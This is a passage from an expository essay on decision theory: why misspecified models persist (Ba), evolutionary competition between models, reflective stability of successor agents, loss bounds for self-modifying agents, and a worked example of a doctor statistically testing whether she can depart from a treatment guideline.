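Statisticians often treat a ratio of 20 as strong evidence, so we can use α = 20.

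Ba's main example is an artist who must choose how hard to work. Her average revenue is (effort + talent) × demand, and the effort costs her effort × (effort + 0.5). Her talent is really 1 and demand is 2, so her best effort is 1, which earns her 4 − 1.5 = 2.5. She has a fixed opinion of her talent and works out the demand from her sales:

| Talent she believes in | Effort | Actual revenue | Demand she infers | Best effort at that demand |
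|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (underconfident) | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 (underconfident) | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 1 (correct) | 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 (overconfident) | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

An underconfident artist goes back and forth between two levels of effort. No single level of demand fits her sales at both, so a model with the correct value for her talent eventually fits them more than 20 times better, and she switches to it. An overconfident artist blames poor sales on low demand and stops making an effort. Her sales then match her predictions exactly, so the correct model can't fit them any better and she doesn't switch, even though she earns 2 instead of 2.5.

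Ba proves that a mistaken model has a chance of lasting against every possible rival, including the truth, only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that its user might settle into. This condition doesn't depend on α, so even a very stubborn agent will eventually give up a model that keeps making wrong predictions. Under some technical conditions, for the model to last, the agent must also initially assign a probability of at least 1/α (5% when α = 20) to the hypotheses that fit such an equilibrium.

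The second requirement can work against a correct model. Suppose a correct model contains so many hypotheses that it assigns the true one a probability of only 2%. A rival with a single hypothesis that fits what the agent sees will eventually have a ratio of about 1 / 0.02 = 50, and the agent will switch to it. The rival may fit only because of how the agent behaves after switching. In Ba's application to politics, a crude two-sided view can permanently replace a correct but more complicated one, because people who adopt the crude view choose news outlets whose reports agree with it.

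Which models last also depends on the test an agent uses to compare them. An agent could instead compare only the best-fitting hypothesis from each model. A larger model that contains all the hypotheses of a smaller one then never fits worse, so an agent that switches to it never switches back. *Online Appendix for "Robust Misspecified Models"* (Ba, 2025) shows that if rival models can be arbitrarily complicated, no model can last against all of them under this test, however high the threshold for switching.

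A rule is not a model, but an agent may keep a rule because of a model of its own skill. If it never makes exceptions and never sees how they would have turned out, "my exceptions usually fail" and "my exceptions usually succeed" fit its experience equally well. The ratio stays at 1, so the agent keeps the rule at any threshold. In *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts*, another version of the paper, Ba (2021) similarly finds that investors who are extremely pessimistic about the stock market stay out of it and never learn that they are wrong, while extreme optimists trade and gradually discover their mistake.

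The comparison is limited because Ba's agent judges models by how well they predict, not by how much good they do. Hammurabi's law may have prevented crimes even though the belief behind it was false. A community that adopted a more accurate model of drowning would have needed another way to discourage false accusations.

A high threshold also prevents an agent from constantly changing its mind. *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification* (Lanzani, 2025) describes an agent who fears that all its models may be wrong, but worries less when they have explained past observations well. This can make its behaviour cycle. A rule-follower could go through a similar cycle if it relaxes after a few good years, makes exceptions, gets into trouble and becomes strict again.

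### Competition between models

We can also imagine a population in which successful models spread, rather than one agent choosing between models. *Misspecified Learning and Evolutionary Stability* (He and Libgober, 2020, revised 2025) studies agents who meet in pairs to play one of several games. Each agent keeps its model for life, adopts the belief within that model that best fits its data, and acts on that belief. It can also tell which model its opponent holds. Model A is *evolutionarily stable* against model B if agents with model A earn at least as much on average as agents with model B whenever B's share of the population is small enough.

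A correct model is not always stable against a mistaken one. He and Libgober discuss competing firms that misjudge demand. For example, suppose two firms sell the same product, production is free, and the price is 12 minus their combined output. If both firms know this, each produces 4 units, the price is 4, and each earns 16.

Suppose that a few firms think the price depends only on their own output. Such a firm ignores its competitor, so the competitor has to adjust. The mistaken firm makes 6, the competitor makes 3, and the price is 3. The mistaken firm earns 18 and the competitor 9. From its sales, the mistaken firm concludes that the price is 6 minus half its own output. This fits its data because the competitor makes less when the mistaken firm makes more. If the formula were true, 6 would be the best output. Two mistaken firms that met would drive the price down to zero, but that hardly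 matters while such firms are rare.

The mistaken firm also adapts. If the market doubles, so that the price is 24 minus combined output, the firm revises its formula, produces 12 units and earns 72. Two well-informed firms would earn 64 each. A firm certain of the old formula would still produce 6 units and earn only 54.

He and Libgober show that a mistaken model can displace a correct one when, in at least one game, agents with the correct model get a lower payoff than they would by committing to the best strategy and letting the opponent respond. In some sets of games, a single fixed false belief is enough to displace the correct model. They also give a geometric condition under which no fixed belief can do better than the correct model, and only a mistaken model that learns from data can displace it.

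A mistaken model that does badly while it is rare can also do well once it is common, because its adherents then learn mostly from games with each other, which may lead them to more useful beliefs. Different models can also coexist, as He and Libgober find in the centipede game, where players take turns to continue or stop. Players who wrongly assume that their opponent behaves the same way at several points in the game can survive alongside players who don't make that mistake.

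Rules can spread in a similar way. Refusing low offers may be profitable because of how others respond, even if those who refuse are wrong about why they should. A rule may also fail for its first few followers but work well once many people follow it. None of this helps the investor, because the market doesn't react when she adopts a rule. When nobody responds to an agent's beliefs, false beliefs can't do better in the long run than knowing the truth.

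### Approving a successor

Evolution replaces one kind of agent with another, but an agent that can rewrite itself or build a successor chooses its own replacement. A way of choosing is *reflectively consistent* if an agent that uses it would approve a successor that chooses the same way, and *reflectively stable* if the agent would approve only such a successor.

A satisficer can be consistent but not stable. It accepts any option whose expected utility is high enough, say at least 70. If it expects a copy of itself to achieve 75 and a maximiser to achieve 95, it would approve either as its successor. Suppose it has a 10% chance of building a maximiser each time it rebuilds itself, and maximisers build only maximisers. After 20 rebuilds, there is an 88% chance that a maximiser will be in charge.

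A way of choosing can be stable without being good. A naive maximiser's own estimates imply that maximising is the best policy, so unless other agents respond to how it chooses, it will want its successors to maximise by the same estimates, however badly it predicts.

A rule-follower may be less stable than she seems. If the investor's rule against selling covers only her own sales, she has to decide whether to hire a broker who sells, or install a trading program, using the judgement she adopted the rule to avoid. She can prevent this by extending the rule to any person or program that acts for her and to changes in the rule itself. But if the rule is bad, or becomes bad, extending it this way makes it much harder to correct.

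### How much a self-modifying agent can lose

Everitt and colleagues proved in 2016 that the ability to rewrite itself does no harm to a perfectly rational agent. Tětek and colleagues asked what happens if the agent is slightly imperfect. They used the same model as for small errors in probabilities. If each step counts as a fraction γ of the one before, the agent can gain at most 1/(1 − γ) in total. They considered four imperfections:

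- A *poor optimiser* may choose an option whose total value is up to ε below the best, even by its own estimates.
- An agent with *wrong utilities* misjudges how good each step is by up to ε.
- An agent with *wrong probabilities* misjudges the chance of what happens next by up to ε.
- An *impatient* agent uses a γ that is lower than the correct fraction, c.

The table gives the limits they proved. The last column uses ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.9, with c = 0.99 for the impatient agent.

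| Imperfection | Limit on the loss | Share of the maximum in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Poor optimiser | ε/γ^(t−1) at step t, up to the maximum | 0.1% at step 1, 10% at step 45, 100% from step 67 |
| Wrong utilities | 2ε/(1 − γ) | 2% |
| Wrong probabilities | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | 17% |
| Impatience | about (2c^k − 1)/(1 − c), where γ^k = ½ | 87% |

The impatient agent can lose so much because it may prefer seven good steps followed by nothing to seven empty steps followed by good ones for ever. But the limit on how much an agent can lose grows with self-modification only for the poor optimiser. At the start, this agent values everything from step 67 onwards at only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶ ≈ 0.0095. Losing all of it falls within the agent's 0.01 margin of error, so it may accept a change that ruins its later performance. The other three agents reject any change that looks worse by their own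 standards. Those standards are slightly wrong, but rewriting themselves can't make these agents lose more than they could have lost anyway.

An agent that predicts badly but optimises well resembles the agent with wrong probabilities. Rewriting itself doesn't raise the limit on its loss, but it doesn't necessarily correct its errors either, because it judges every change by the same wrong probabilities. Most real agents would also make mistakes in working out which change is best. The limits on loss from different imperfections add up, so even a small tendency to optimise poorly could eventually cause more loss than the rest.

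These are again worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues assume that the agent can make any change at any time and that no human operator can correct it. The growing loss matters if the designers cared about the distant future and used a low γ only to make the calculations manageable. If the agent instead has good reason to care less about later steps, it loses at most ε by that standard.

Tětek and colleagues point out that an agent might not benefit from knowing how large its errors are, because any reasoning it does about them is subject to the same errors.

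### Judging one's own improvement

This difficulty also affects people who have adopted a rule because they predict badly. Suppose a doctor always follows a treatment guideline because she was right in only 40% of the cases where she departed from it. A right exception gains 1 and a wrong one loses 1, so her exceptions lost 0.2 each on average. After further training, she feels she would now be right 60% of the time. If that is true, she meets Heiner's condition for making exceptions, and each exception she passes up loses her patients 0.2 on average.

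But her feeling comes from the same judgement that used to mislead her. Suppose the training works for 30% of doctors. Among those it helps, 90% feel they have improved, but so do 70% of the others. The probability that it has helped her is then 0.27 / (0.27 + 0.49) ≈ 36%, and she should expect about 47% of her exceptions to the guideline to be right. She should keep following it for now, though there is a fair chance she no longer needs it. Asking whether her new estimates are well calibrated won't settle the question, because by Dawid's theorem a coherent forecaster always expects her own estimates to be well calibrated.

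She needs a record of how often her exceptions would be right. In some cases, a later test result will show which treatment was right, whichever she gave. In those cases, she can follow the guideline, write down each exception she would have made, and later count how many would have been right.

She should also decide in advance how good her record must be before she starts making exceptions. Suppose she requires a record that is at least 20 times as likely if she is right 60% of the time as if she is right 40% of the time. Each proposed exception that turns out right multiplies this ratio by 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and each wrong one divides it by 1.5. She needs eight more right than wrong, since 1.5⁷ ≈ 17 and 1.5⁸ ≈ 26. If she has improved to 60%, this will take about 40 proposed exceptions on average. If she is still at 40%, the chance that she will ever get there is only (0.4 / 0.6)⁸ ≈ 4%.

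This protection is an example of Ville's inequality, which Ba uses to prove that models can last. Under the inequality, the chance of a rival ever beating the true hypothesis by a factor of α is at most 1/α. Many ordinary statistical tests give no such guarantee when people repeat them. If the doctor tested after every case whether she was right more than 40% of the time, accepting a 5% risk of error each time, she would eventually find an improvement even if there was none.

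The guarantee depends on the doctor counting her errors honestly. Suppose she is still right only 40% of the time but excuses one in five of her errors, perhaps because the patient was unusual. She then counts herself right in 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 52% of cases, and her record is certain to pass the test eventually, after about 200 cases on average. Somebody else should therefore do the scoring, preferably without knowing which treatment she favoured. The scorer doesn't need to predict any better than she does, because judging an outcome afterwards is usually easier than foreseeing it.

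If nobody can tell how an exception would have turned out, the doctor has to make some to find out whether her judgement has improved. She could start with minor complaints, where a mistake does a tenth as much harm. If she hasn't improved, forty such trials would lose 0.8 on average, as much as four exceptions in serious cases. She should choose at random which minor cases to decide by her own judgement, because otherwise she might pick the easy ones.

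An agent who judges well in minor cases may not judge well in serious ones, especially if temptation grows with the stakes, as it did for the agent with the promises. Some rules also work because other people see the agent keep them, and breaking such a rule as a test can destroy it. For example, a treasurer can't test her judgement by stealing small sums without putting other people's trust in her at risk.

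The doctor might also wonder whether she has become good at judging older patients, heart cases, or cases she sees in the morning. The more such ideas she tests, the more likely it is that one will pass by luck, as with separate tests of calibration. Ba likewise finds that even the true model may not last if the agent can consider any number of rivals, but that the earlier results still hold if the number of rivals is limited and the threshold is set high enough to match. With twenty ideas, the doctor could keep the total risk below 5% by requiring a factor of 400 for each. She would then need 15 more right exceptions than wrong ones for an idea to pass.

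The review can still make mistakes. If the doctor has improved only to 45%, she has a 20% chance of passing at some point, even though her exceptions still do slightly more harm than good. She should therefore keep counting after she passes, and return to the guideline if her wrong exceptions since then outnumber the right ones by eight. At 45%, this would take about 80 exceptions on average and lose 8 in total.

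She will also be tempted to change the review. After 31 cases, she may have only five more right than wrong and feel sure that five is enough. If she lowers the threshold then, she is relying on her feeling of improvement after all. She can avoid this by applying any change only to records that begin after she makes it, much as Kydland and Prescott wanted a two-year delay before new policy rules took effect. If an agent can rewrite itself, this restriction must also cover changes to the program that carries out the review.
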